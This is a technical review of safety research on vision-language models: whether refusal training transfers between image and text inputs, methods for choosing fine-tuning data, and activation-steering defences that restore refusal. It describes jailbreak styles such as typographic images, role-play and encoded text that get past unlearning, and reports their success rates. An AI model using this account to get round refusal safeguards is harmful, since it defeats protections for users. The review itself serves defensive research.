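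The ratio of 0.96 for IDEFICS under Llama Guard reflects weak protection in both channels more than strong transfer, since 7.9% of the image-text attacks still succeeded. Its accuracy on VQA-v2 also fell from 23.7% to 11.5% after unlearning, while the other two models lost almost no accuracy.

The tests may account for some of the asymmetry. FigStep prompts all request harmful content in one blunt format, whereas the 72 typed requests include academic questions, indirect questions and fictional scenes. Some of the academic and indirect questions could be answered from a textbook, so answering them isn't necessarily a failure. The gap might have been smaller if image unlearning had been tested only on blunt typed requests.

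Chakraborty and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on typed requests after unlearning on FigStep, which gives limited evidence about transfer from images to text. ASR fell by 32% when measured with Llama Guard and by 35% when measured with refusal strings, which again suggests weak transfer. Human raters found a much larger fall, from 46.15% to 5.2%, but they rated only 252 answers across all the models and test sets.

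### Which weights carry the protection

*One Modality to Forget Them All* repeated image unlearning with LoRA attached to different components of the VLM to find out which one matters. Each cell below gives the ASR on image-text attacks, then on typed requests, both measured by matching refusal strings.

| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% / 73.6% | 90.1% / 95.2% | 76.5% / 100.0% |
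| Vision encoder | 59.9% / 73.6% | 26.9% / 96.1% | 50.8% / 100.0% |
| Fusion mechanism | 41.3% / 73.6% | 83.3% / 100.0% | 3.5% / 100.0% |
| Language model | 0.3% / 44.4% | 0.4% / 2.8% | 0.0% / 4.2% |
| Fusion and language model | 0.1% / 26.4% | 88.5% / 91.7% | 0.0% / 36.1% |

Training protected against typed requests only when it changed the language model. This was inevitable for LLaVA, because typed questions bypass its other two parts. In IDEFICS, training only the fusion layers cut the ASR on image-text attacks from 76.5% to 3.5%, but the model still refused none of the typed requests. Testing only one channel can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

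Training the fusion mechanism together with the language model had no consistent effect. It helped LLaVA, hurt IDEFICS and failed altogether on InstructBLIP, where even the attacks with images kept succeeding. (The paper's discussion calls the InstructBLIP result identical to training the language model alone, but the full results in its appendix contradict this.)

One result in the table also conflicts with the main experiment. Training only the language model of IDEFICS on the same image-text data left an ASR of 31.9% on typed requests in the main experiment but 4.2% here, though the procedure was nominally the same. If two runs can differ that much, IDEFICS's transfer ratio could be 0.68 or 0.96 by the same judge, and a single run per model is weak evidence for small differences between designs.

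### How much the fusion design explains

The researchers attribute the differences to coupling and capacity. InstructBLIP's Q-Former compresses every image into 32 vectors, which ties the image channel closely to the language model's processing of text, so a change learned through one channel reaches the other. Gated cross-attention in IDEFICS also couples the channels closely, but it spreads the connection over many layers, and plain unlearning uses only part of it. LLaVA's projector places image vectors beside the text, which in their view lets the language model develop separate ways of processing the two.

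This fits the image-to-text results, but so do other explanations. Each design appears in only one model, and the models also differ in their vision encoders and training data. The language model stayed frozen during visual training in InstructBLIP and IDEFICS but was updated in LLaVA. LLaVA's language model could therefore have learned responses specific to images, which could explain its weaker transfer as well as the projector does. Like LLaVA, InstructBLIP places its image vectors beside the text, so any effect of its design would have to come from compressing the image into 32 vectors, not from how those vectors enter the language model.

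Measurements inside the models are inconclusive. The researchers compared how much each layer changed after text unlearning and after image unlearning, and the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.71. Both changed the last eight or so layers most. The researchers also used centred kernel alignment to measure how similar a model's internal activations were before and after training, where 1 means no change. In five of the six combinations of model and training direction, transfer was stronger where training had changed the other channel's activations more. The exception was LLaVA after text unlearning, whose attack success rate on FigStep fell from 86% to 1% although its activations for harmful images barely changed, with a similarity of 0.95. The researchers infer that unlearning had mostly moved the point at which the model refuses, close to the output.

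All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2023. The researchers caution that larger models, or models trained on images and text together from the start, may behave differently.

### When the typography changes

If unlearning mainly shifts the decision to refuse, requests that look different from the training examples may get through. To test this, the researchers took the three models that had undergone text unlearning and gave them a new set of typographic images. They report 90 images in 11 styles, including direct questions, role-play, fictional framing, other languages and disguised or encoded text. (Most of the published percentages fit a set of 104 images, not 90.)

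LLaVA failed to refuse 69.2% of the images, InstructBLIP 57.7% and IDEFICS 64.4%. Llama Guard flagged fewer of their answers as unsafe (16.3%, 19.2% and 39.4%, respectively). The same models' attack success rates on FigStep had dropped to between 0.0% and 4.4%.

The two results are compatible because FigStep contains only one kind of typographic image. A model can learn to refuse anything in that format, or any blunt request it can read, and still answer a request inside a story. Success on FigStep is therefore weak evidence of robustness to typographic images in general.

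*One Modality to Forget Them All* goes further and describes the 58% to 69% as harmful behaviour that unlearning had suppressed and the attacks recovered. The experiment doesn't show this, for three reasons. First, an answer without a refusal phrase may be harmless, especially when the model can't decode the text in the picture. Second, the study gives no ASR on the new images before unlearning, so readers can't calculate how much protection remained. Third, the researchers didn't test the same requests as typed text in the same 11 styles. If role-play and encoding also work when typed, the weakness lies in the range of styles that unlearning covered, and rendering the words as pixels adds little. Llama Guard's figures are still high enough to show that text unlearning had not made the image channel safe.

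### CrossInf: training only some blocks

The same researchers propose a method called CrossInf to improve transfer without training on the second channel. It looks for the parts of the language model that affect both channels and restricts unlearning to them. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect harmful examples from the channel used for unlearning, and a smaller set of harmful requests from the other channel. The researchers used 100 and 50 to compute the scores.
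2. Divide the language model into blocks, each consisting of one LoRA-adapted module in one layer, such as the query projection in layer 15.
3. For every example and block, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, and keep only the sizes of these two gradients.
4. Put the sizes into two matrices with one row per example, $G_f$ for the unlearning channel and $G_c$ for the other. Then estimate how strongly training on each example in the first set would affect each example in the second:

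$$\mathrm{IF}_b = -\,G_c\, C^{-1} G_f^{\top}, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{n_f}\, G_f^{\top} G_f + \lambda I$$

5. Add up the absolute values of all the entries in $\mathrm{IF}_b$ to get the score of block $b$.
6. Unlearn as before, with the same loss and examples, but train only the $k$% of blocks with the highest scores.

In the formula, $n_f$ is the number of examples from the unlearning channel, and $\lambda I$ is a small addition that keeps the matrix invertible. Requests from the other channel help choose the blocks but are never used for training. Scoring lengthens training by 4% to 9%. Because step 3 discards the direction of each gradient, a high score means that both channels have strong gradients in a block, though these may point in opposite directions.

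According to Llama Guard, LLaVA's ASR on typed requests was 1.4% after image unlearning with CrossInf, compared with 13.9% after plain unlearning. The paper presents this as a 90% reduction, which amounts to a fall from ten flagged answers out of 72 to one. Flagged answers fell from seven to none for IDEFICS and from two to none for InstructBLIP. When measured by refusal strings, however, the ASR rose slightly for LLaVA (from 40.3% to 43.1%) and InstructBLIP (from 3.1% to 5.9%), and fell only for IDEFICS (from 31.9% to 27.8%). The paper also says that CrossInf cannot overcome the limits of LLaVA's design, which is hard to reconcile with its presentation of LLaVA as the leading example of success.

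For typed requests, the researchers used $k=50$ with LLaVA and $k=30$ with the other two models. On the varied typographic images, they reported the best $k$ for each model instead. The full set of non-refusal rates looks like this:

| Model | Plain unlearning | $k=10$ | $k=30$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 76.0% | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7% | 13.5% | 63.5% | 42.9% |
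| IDEFICS | 64.4% | 98.1% | 22.1% | 3.8% |

The best values of $k$ are 30, 10 and 50, and none matches the value adopted for the same model elsewhere. With the adopted values, LLaVA improves only from 69.2% to 62.5%, and InstructBLIP gets worse, from 57.7% to 63.5%. Only IDEFICS keeps a large gain, at 22.1%. The results with the adopted values are fairer because a developer has to fix $k$ before an attacker chooses the images.

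The paper bases its claim of near-zero ASR on Llama Guard flagging none of the answers at $k=30$ or $k=50$ for any model. Llama Guard also flagged none at $k=10$ for IDEFICS, although that model refused fewer than 2% of the images. Either nearly all of its answers were useless to an attacker or the classifier missed harmful ones, and distinguishing the two would require human ratings of those answers. The rates also fluctuate as $k$ grows, which may reflect differences between training runs more than the choice of blocks. CrossInf takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but these results don't yet show that it closes the gap.

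### Facts, and newer models

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer when VLMs unlearn facts is the reverse of the pattern for harmful answers. Multimodal unlearning carried over to typed questions, but text-only unlearning transferred poorly to questions with pictures. The study tested Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion on 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that both model families recognised by name and by picture. Each fact had one question that named the subject and another that showed a picture instead, so the channels matched much more closely than in the tests of harmful requests.

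The content of the images may explain the contrast. A typographic image contains the words of the request, but a portrait doesn't contain the person's name, so unlearning can weaken the connection between the name and a fact without weakening the connection between the face and that fact. If so, FigStep is an unusually easy test for text unlearning. But image content can't be the whole explanation, because Chakraborty and colleagues also saw large reductions on Jailbreak in Pieces, whose attacks depend on optimised images.

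*PULSE* (2025) found incomplete transfer in the other direction too. After multimodal unlearning, accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell from 78.0% to 9.6% for questions with images, but only from 76.8% to 35.2% for text-only questions. The transfer ratio was 0.62. The paper suggests that this unlearning may only break the link between the image and the knowledge.

*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the effect of unlearning a fact depended on whether the model had learned it from images or text. Unlearning through the original channel lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both channels, while unlearning through the other channel had uneven effects. Language models learn most of their harmful knowledge from text, so this finding would help explain why text unlearning protected LLaVA's image channel better than image unlearning protected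 its text channel. It doesn't readily explain the results for Qwen3-VL, which presumably also learned many of the tested facts from text.

A developer who removes harmful answers from a model like Qwen3-VL therefore can't assume either pattern. The test images should include pictures that show the harmful subject without naming it, and text in several typographic styles.

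## Choosing text, image or mixed data for safety fine-tuning

Text examples cost less to collect than image-text pairs, and the unlearning experiments suggest they can protect against attacks through both text and images. Ordinary safety fine-tuning, which trains a model to refuse or to answer cautiously, has mostly worked better against attacks with images when the training examples also include images. But few of these experiments changed only whether the training data was text, images or both, so they don't settle which kind a developer should collect.

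### VLGuard and the case against text alone

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, first measured how much visual training weakens refusals. They sent the same typed questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model it was built on. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest, a text benchmark, and LLaVA 26.5%. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe, but retraining without them lowered LLaVA's rate only to 22.5%.

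VLGuard's training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and an answer explaining what is wrong with the image. Each safe image comes with a safe instruction to follow and an unsafe one to refuse, so the model can't use the picture alone to decide whether to refuse. This gives about 3,000 examples.

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard together with 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own training data. For comparison, they replaced VLGuard with an existing text-only safety dataset and kept the same ordinary examples. The ASRs below count every answer without a refusal phrase as a success:

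| Test | Before | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | 6.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Typed requests with an attack suffix | 78.27% | 8.90% | 13.08% |
| Safe image, unsafe instruction | 87.46% | 85.13% | 0.90% |
| Unsafe image | 72.62% | 56.57% | 0.23% |
| FigStep | 90.40% | 87.00% | 0.00% |

Comparing the suffix attacks with FigStep gives a transfer ratio of only 0.04 from text to images. The ratio from images to text is 0.83, but this overstates the transfer because about a third of VLGuard's examples pair a safe picture with an unsafe typed instruction.

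The ratio of 0.04 is hard to reconcile with the result for text unlearning, which reduced the same model's ASR on FigStep to below 1%. The ordinary examples may explain part of the difference. LLaVA's training data consist mostly of questions about pictures, all with answers. In the text-only run, the model therefore learned refusals from examples without images and saw helpful answers mostly in examples with images, so it could have learned to treat an image as a reason to answer.

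The third row of the table fits this explanation. After text-only training, the model refused every plain typed request but still answered 85% of unsafe instructions that came with a safe image, although the two tests also used different instructions. Text unlearning didn't create the same contrast, because its harmless examples were text too. Repeating the text-only run with ordinary text examples would test this explanation. Zong and colleagues added such examples to VLGuard, where they worked about as well as LLaVA's own data, but didn't try them with the text-only safety data.

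The training mix needed some ordinary data to keep the model from refusing safe questions. After training on VLGuard alone, the model answered only 41.6% of XSTest's safe questions, which sound dangerous but aren't, compared with 91.2% before. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to about 81%. The average score on visual-task benchmarks stayed between 61 and 63 throughout, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

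### Threatening images without refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model more cautious without showing it any refusals, according to Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*. They generated 700 menacing images of things like dim rooms, warning signs and surveillance screens, and produced 4,200 neutral questions about them, with factual answers. They hypothesized that a model trained on such images becomes more vigilant. They froze the vision encoder and trained only the language model, using LoRA.

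GPT-4o judged the results on three benchmarks of attacks with images: FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL. The table gives the average ASR over the three, followed by the share of harmless MM-Vet requests that the models refused.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, VLGuard | ASR, threat images | Over-refusal, VLGuard | Over-refusal, threat images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.77% | 14.37% | 14.18% | 8.95% | 2.62% |
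| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.12% | 15.98% | 15.88% | 10.82% | 3.45% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 48.52% | 19.26% | 18.68% | 13.28% | 2.35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.71% | 23.97% | 23.76% | 12.65% | 1.82% |

The two kinds of training data gave almost the same average protection, but the threat images caused far less over-refusal.

Yang and colleagues also compared three kinds of training data on all four models: the threat images with their neutral questions, text-only safety data, and a mixture of the two. The threat-image data alone gave the lowest ASR on every model, 4 to 7 points below the mixture. The paper shows the individual ASRs only as bars in a chart. It also doesn't give the sizes of the text-only and mixed sets, so the mixture could have done worse because it contained text or because it contained fewer threat images.

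The comparison also changed both the channel and the content of the examples. The image examples contained neutral descriptions, while the paper says that the text in the mixture added explicit signals to refuse. We therefore can't tell from the result whether images work better than text or neutral descriptions work better than refusals.

Yang and colleagues conclude that safety learned in one channel does not transfer to the other, but they tested only attacks with images. Without an attack success rate for text-only requests, their experiment can't measure a transfer gap in either direction. They argue that text training changes only the language model and leaves the visual pathway as it was. That can't explain why image training worked better, because their image training also changes only the language model.

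Their analysis of Qwen2.5-VL gives some reason to expect transfer to text. They found a feature in a middle layer of the language model that became more active after training. Strengthening it in the original model lowered the attack success rate by 18%, and removing it from the trained model raised the rate by 14%. Typed requests pass through the same layer, so training on threat images might also protect against typed attacks.

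The wording of the data can matter more than the choice between image and mixed data. In a smaller test with 60 images, Yang and colleagues varied which language model wrote the image descriptions and answers. Qwen2.5-VL's ASR on FigStep fell from 35.6% to 12.0% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them, but only to 22.2–28.8% with three stronger models. They think GPT-4o-mini did best because its short, concrete descriptions produced more consistently threatening images. None of their ablations paired ordinary pictures with the same style of answer, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the threats in the images.

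### Training on both channels

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) included both text and image attacks in the reinforcement learning for *CoSMo-RL*. They automatically reworded and disguised unsafe text requests. For requests with images, they used GPT-4o to pick out the parts of the image related to the question. Training first built general reasoning skills, then rewarded safety and general ability together. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's share of safe responses on MM-SafetyBench from 70.4% to 90.9%.

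Ding and colleagues did not train a version on only one channel, so their results don't show that both were necessary. They did compare training on the two together with training on one after the other. The test was MSSBench, which has 1,960 image-text pairs, half of them safe situations and half unsafe:

| Training order | Safe situations accepted | Unsafe situations handled safely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
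| Images, then text | 98.17% | 23.33% | 60.75% |
| Text, then images | 96.00% | 32.00% | 64.00% |
| Both together | 86.50% | 55.33% | 70.92% |

Joint training gave the best average and handled far more unsafe situations safely, but it also rejected the most safe requests, at 13.5%. The paper criticises the text-then-images version for rejecting too many safe requests, although that version rejected only 4% of them.

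Testing with typed questions alone would have missed this drawback, because acceptance of the safe questions in XSTest rose from 91.2% in the original model to 99.2% after joint training. Joint training also lowered the score on IF-Eval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 86.3% to 74.9%. Ding and colleagues call this no significant drop, but it would probably matter to a developer whose product depends on precise instructions.

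Including images in the training data doesn't ensure that a model uses them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built the *SafeEraser* unlearning benchmark from 3,000 images, with 9,600 harmful question-answer pairs to forget and as many harmless ones to retain. One method they tested was preference optimisation, which trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse the harmful questions. ASR on held-out harmful examples fell from 64.5% to 0.1%, and the average score on ordinary benchmarks barely changed (64.4 to 63.7).

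After fine-tuning on image-text data, the model refused every request in a test that paired questions from the harmful set with harmless images. It had apparently learned to refuse based on the wording of the questions, whatever the image showed.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 9,600 examples that paired the same questions with harmless images and the original model's answers. Refusals in the test fell from 100% to 30.3%, while ASR on the held-out harmful examples rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The added examples vary the image for a given question, while VLGuard varies the instruction for a given image. A dataset needs both kinds of variation for the model to learn to judge the image and text together.

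### What could reconcile the results

Text unlearning and fine-tuning on text refusals may differ in how well they transfer to images because they train different things. Unlearning makes the harmful answer less likely, and that answer is text whether the request came as text or as an image. Fine-tuning on refusals teaches the model to recognise certain requests, and it may not recognise them in a picture. This would explain why text-only training worked on FigStep in the unlearning studies but failed for Zong and colleagues, though the ordinary examples they used could also explain it.

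The choice of data is separate from the choice of which weights to train. In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning within a single channel or component from cross-modal fine-tuning. They put *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) in the cross-modal group because it uses an image-text dataset. But its method changes only the vision encoder, so it can't protect against text-only requests, whereas training the language model on the same data could.

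Safety data needs variety in forms of attack more than in topics. When Zong and colleagues left out all privacy examples, LLaVA-1.5 still refused every unsafe image about privacy in their test, so refusals can extend to new topics. They extend less reliably to new forms of attack, since Chakraborty and colleagues got weak results when they fine-tuned on FigStep alone. A broad text set can therefore work better than a narrow image set, even if images are the better channel.

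Which fine-tuning data look best can depend on the test set. On all four models that Yang and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on VLGuard gave a lower ASR than fine-tuning on the threat images on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, but a higher one on SPA-VL. For LLaVA-1.5, the ASR on FigStep was 8.80% with VLGuard and 14.20% with the threat images, while on SPA-VL it was 42.64% and 32.45%. The two datasets nearly tie on average when the three benchmarks have equal weight, but a developer whose users mostly upload documents might reasonably give FigStep more weight.

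### Settling the choice for one model

To compare text, image and mixed data fairly, a developer can write one set of harmful requests and present it in different forms. One version of the model trains on text alone, with descriptions replacing the pictures. A second trains on image-text pairs, and a third on half of each. A fourth trains only on ordinary examples, to show how much fine-tuning changes the model without any safety data.

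These should stay the same in all versions that receive safety data:

- the total number of safety examples and training steps
- the target answers, whether refusals or cautious explanations
- the weights that training can change
- the ordinary examples, which should include both typed questions and questions about images, so that the presence of an image never predicts whether to answer

Each version needs several training runs, because a difference of 4 to 7 points could come from chance. Once the best channel is clear, the developer can vary the target answers or the trained weights, one at a time.

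The tests should cover typed attacks and the same range of images as tests of unlearning. A matching set should measure over-refusal with harmless typed questions that sound dangerous, suspicious questions with harmless images, and harmless questions about alarming images.

Training takes little compute at this scale. Full fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard took less than an hour on two A100 graphics cards, and training on the threat images took 3 to 6 hours on a single L20. Collecting the data can cost more. Zong and colleagues stopped at 2,000 training images because of the price of GPT-4V, which wrote their instructions and answers. Since text is cheaper, the developer should add one more version, trained on as many text examples as the image-text budget would buy. Comparing it with the image-text version shows which kind of data works better for the same money, though not which works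 better per example.

It helps to set a limit on over-refusal in each channel before looking at the results. Among the versions within both limits, the safest choice is the one whose more vulnerable channel has the lowest ASR, since an attacker can choose the channel.

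## Why refusal weakens when an image is added, and how to restore it at run time

Safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A developer can instead change the activations, the vectors that the model computes at each layer while it processes a request. This can only work if the language model still has a working refusal mechanism that images fail to trigger. Experiments from 2026 mostly support that view, but their results conflict on how the image changes the activations.

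### How to compute a refusal direction

A language model keeps one vector for each position in its input and revises it layer by layer. The vector at the last position can draw on the whole request, including any image, so researchers usually study that one. Call it $h^\ell(x)$ for request $x$ at layer $\ell$. They record it for typed requests that the model refused and for typed requests that it answered, average each group and subtract:

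$$r^\ell = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}} h^\ell(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ans}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ans}}} h^\ell(x)$$

The result is the refusal direction, which separates refused requests from answered ones. Dividing it by its length gives $\hat r^\ell$, and the projection $h^\ell(x)\cdot\hat r^\ell$ measures how far a request lies towards refusal. Steering adds a positive multiple of $\hat r^\ell$ to the activations, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

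Researchers differ in which answered requests they compare with the refused ones. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so the two groups differ in harmfulness as well as refusal. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses harmful requests for both groups. This isolates refusal better, but a well-trained model answers few harmful typed requests, so the answered group has few examples to average.

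As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that activations have two coordinates instead of thousands. The model refuses harmful typed requests at (5, 1) and (7, 1) and answers harmless ones at (1, 1) and (3, 1). The group averages are (6, 1) and (2, 1), so the refusal direction is (4, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Assume that the model refuses whenever this coordinate exceeds 4, halfway between the averages. Now the same requests arrive through images, and this moves every activation by (−4, 5):

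| Request | Typed | Through an image | After subtracting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (5, 1) refused | (1, 6) answered | (5, 1) refused |
| Harmful B | (7, 1) refused | (3, 6) answered | (7, 1) refused |
| Harmless A | (1, 1) answered | (−3, 6) answered | (1, 1) answered |
| Harmless B | (3, 1) answered | (−1, 6) answered | (3, 1) answered |

The model now answers every request, although the harmful and harmless requests are as far apart as before. Subtracting the shift completely restores the original refusals. It would not help if the image had also given all four requests the same first coordinate, because subtracting the same vector from each would leave those coordinates equal.

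### Does the shift cause the failure?

Earlier work mostly showed that refusals fail when an image shifts the model's internal representations, without showing why. According to Zhang and colleagues, CMRM, which subtracts the average shift, relies on a correlation between that shift and missed refusals. They also discuss TGA, which trains a model to remove the gap between image and text representations. In their view, neither line of work established whether the model lacks a refusal mechanism for images or has one that images bypass.

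They tested this on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. Using a direction computed from typed requests, they pushed the activations of 20 harmless image requests towards refusal and recorded how far each had to move before the model refused. They used the median distance as their estimate of the refusal boundary for images. They then took 50 harmless image requests per model and pushed their activations by that distance in three different directions. The table cells show the share of these requests that the model refused.

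| Direction of the push | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards refusal | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| Away from refusal | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| At right angles | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The first row alone proves little, since a push of the median distance should by construction cause about half of the requests to be refused. The other two rows are stronger evidence because pushes of the same size in other directions seldom cause refusals. The mechanism that produces refusals therefore still works when the input includes an image. But all these requests were harmless, so the test does not show that the direction separates harmful images from harmless ones.

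Zhang and colleagues also measured where harmful requests fall without any intervention. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of the typed versions lay beyond the boundary, compared with 42.59% of the image versions. The share fell from 88.99% to 51.85% in Llama 3.2 Vision, and from 31.89% to zero in LLaVA-1.5. These shares roughly follow the same models' refusal rates, but this evidence is only observational.

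Guo and colleagues intervened on the shift itself. They used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, which accept audio as well as images and text. For 472 harmful requests, they averaged the difference between the activations of a version in several media and those of the typed version. They then removed the part of this average that lay along the refusal direction:

$$g^\ell = g^\ell_{\text{raw}} - \frac{g^\ell_{\text{raw}}\cdot r^\ell}{\|r^\ell\|^2}\,r^\ell$$

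The remainder, $g^\ell$, is at right angles to $r^\ell$. In the toy example, it would be the 5 in the second coordinate without the −4 in the first. Requests with a larger projection onto $g^\ell$ had a higher ASR, and the refused and answered harmful requests among them overlapped more along the refusal direction. However, requests in the same medium cluster together, and image-only requests shifted most, so the trend may partly reflect other differences between media.

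The intervention avoids that problem. Guo and colleagues subtracted $\lambda g^\ell$ at every layer, using the same strength $\lambda$ for all requests, and ASR generally fell as $\lambda$ grew. This subtraction cannot move a request along the refusal direction at the layer where it is applied. The movement towards refusal appeared in later layers and was much stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to the failures, though a control like the one Zhang and colleagues used, a random push of equal size, would make it stronger. The shift is also averaged over images and audio, so it does not isolate the effect of images.

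### A picture beside the words or in place of them

Turning a typed request into its image version usually adds a picture and also removes harmful words from the typed text. Removing those words could weaken refusal even if the picture had no effect.

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) paired each of 300 unsafe pictures with two typed questions, one that named the harmful activity and one that referred to it only indirectly. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions had similar activations along an axis for general meaning but very different ones along the refusal axis. Explicit harmful words raised the models' tendency to refuse even with the picture present.

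*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. On most of these models, the plain typed request rarely succeeded, and adding a harmless, unrelated picture made little difference. Images built by published attacks raised ASR substantially. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a blank image could make a VLM answer a harmful typed request, so the mere presence of an image may matter less in newer models.

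Chen and colleagues then tried to find out which property of the attack images matters:

- Replacing each request's picture with one generated for another request lowered ASR by about 12 points on Qwen3-VL-8B. The other models showed no detectable effect or gave results that were hard to interpret.
- Changing the number of separate regions in an image had no detectable effect once the embedded request stayed equally visible. Earlier versions of this test had changed both at once.
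- A difference in padding and borders coincided with a 19-point gap on Gemma-3-4B, though with only one answer per request.
- Pixel entropy and compressed file size did not reliably distinguish the pieces of attack images from ordinary photographs, so a filter that looks only for dense images would be a poor defence.

The 12-point effect is modest, since judges in this study disagreed by roughly 10 points. It still suggests that the relation between a picture and a request can matter, and a single vector for "an image is present" would not capture that relation.

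If researchers estimate the shift by subtracting the model's activations on typed harmful requests from its activations on the image versions, the average difference includes the effect of the missing words as well as that of the picture. Correcting for it may add some of the signal of harmful words to every request, even harmless ones. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by removing the part of the shift along the refusal direction, but other directions may also encode harmfulness.

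### Subtracting the shift: ShiftDC and ReGap

ShiftDC, a method from 2025, estimates the shift separately for each request. As Guo and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues describe it, it works in three steps:

1. Write a text-only version of the request, with a caption in place of the image.
2. Run both versions and subtract the activations of the text version from those of the original.
3. Remove the part of this difference that lies along the refusal direction, then generate the answer.

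The caption has to preserve whatever makes the request harmful. The model must also be able to recognise the harm in the text version.

Guo and colleagues propose ReGap, which uses their average shift $g^\ell$ and adjusts the strength of the correction to the request:

1. Run the request up to a chosen middle or late layer and record its projection onto the refusal direction.
2. Run it again with a small correction, $0.1\,g^\ell$ subtracted at each earlier layer, and measure how much the projection rises.
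3. If the rise exceeds a threshold, choose a strong correction, and otherwise a weak one or none.
4. Process the full input with that correction, then generate the answer without further changes.

The second step relies on the finding that harmful requests move towards refusal once the shift shrinks. The table compares both methods with plain steering, which adds the refusal direction to every request. The first ASR column covers requests made only through images. The last column gives accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions about images.

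| Model | Defence | ASR, images | ASR, MM-SafetyBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | None | 82.1% | 76.8% | 25.0% |
| | ShiftDC | 53.0% | 46.3% | 25.2% |
| | Plain steering | 3.5% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| | ReGap | 17.1% | 14.2% | 25.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | None | 86.4% | 69.8% | 43.4% |
| | ShiftDC | 70.7% | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| | Plain steering | 6.5% | 23.6% | 16.2% |
| | ReGap | 30.6% | 65.4% | 45.4% |
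| Qwen3-Omni-30B | None | 83.8% | 58.1% | 50.0% |
| | ShiftDC | 54.1% | 26.9% | 40.4% |
| | Plain steering | 49.8% | 21.0% | 25.6% |
| | ReGap | 48.5% | 36.3% | 50.6% |

Plain steering usually gave the lowest ASR, but it cut utility by about half or more. ReGap preserved utility on all three models, but about half of the image attacks still succeeded on Qwen3-Omni, and ReGap barely changed the MM-SafetyBench result on MiniCPM-o.

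The MiniCPM-o result is puzzling because ReGap's signal identified every harmful image-text request in a separate check. For the other two models, the numbers of missed requests are consistent with a test on three image versions of the same MM-SafetyBench sample, so the check probably used the benchmark on which the defence failed. If so, ReGap classified the requests as harmful and applied the strong correction, which was still too weak to make the model refuse. A signal this accurate might be more useful for triggering a fixed refusal. However, the harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets, which can make them easier to tell apart.

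Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal directly. The closest evidence is that ReGap applied the strong correction to at most 1.4% of harmless image-text requests. We can't infer from this how many harmless requests the model refused, and even the weak setting changed the activations on Qwen2.5-Omni.

### Re-centring with coloured images: MARS

MARS, the method of D'Incà and colleagues, needs no harmful images. They developed it after a first attempt failed. In that attempt, they computed the refusal direction from typed text and steered image requests along it, which made the models refuse harmful pictures more often, but also harmless ones. Steering at one layer of Gemma 3 made it refuse 96.4% of the harmless pictures.

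The activations suggested a reason. In Gemma 3, harmful and harmless pictures alike already pointed strongly towards refusal, so the projection reflected the presence of a picture more than its content. D'Incà and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of a picture with no content and removed it:

1. Compute the refusal direction at each layer from about 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed instructions, keeping the ones that the model refused and answered, respectively.
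2. Run 128 randomly coloured images through the model and average their activations to get $\mu^\ell_{\text{neu}}$. As few as eight images gave similar results.
3. Choose one layer using typed text alone. The score rewards layers where the refusal direction stays similar on a second dataset, where harmful and harmless requests separate well, and where harmless ones lie safely on the answered side.
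4. For a new request, compute $h_c = h^\ell - \mu^\ell_{\text{neu}}$ and project it onto $\hat r^\ell$. If the projection is zero or negative, change nothing.
5. If it is positive, add $\rho\,\hat r^\ell$ to the original activations, where $\rho$ is the distance from $h_c$ to the nearer of the two averages for refused and answered text. Apply this throughout the input and to the first generated token.

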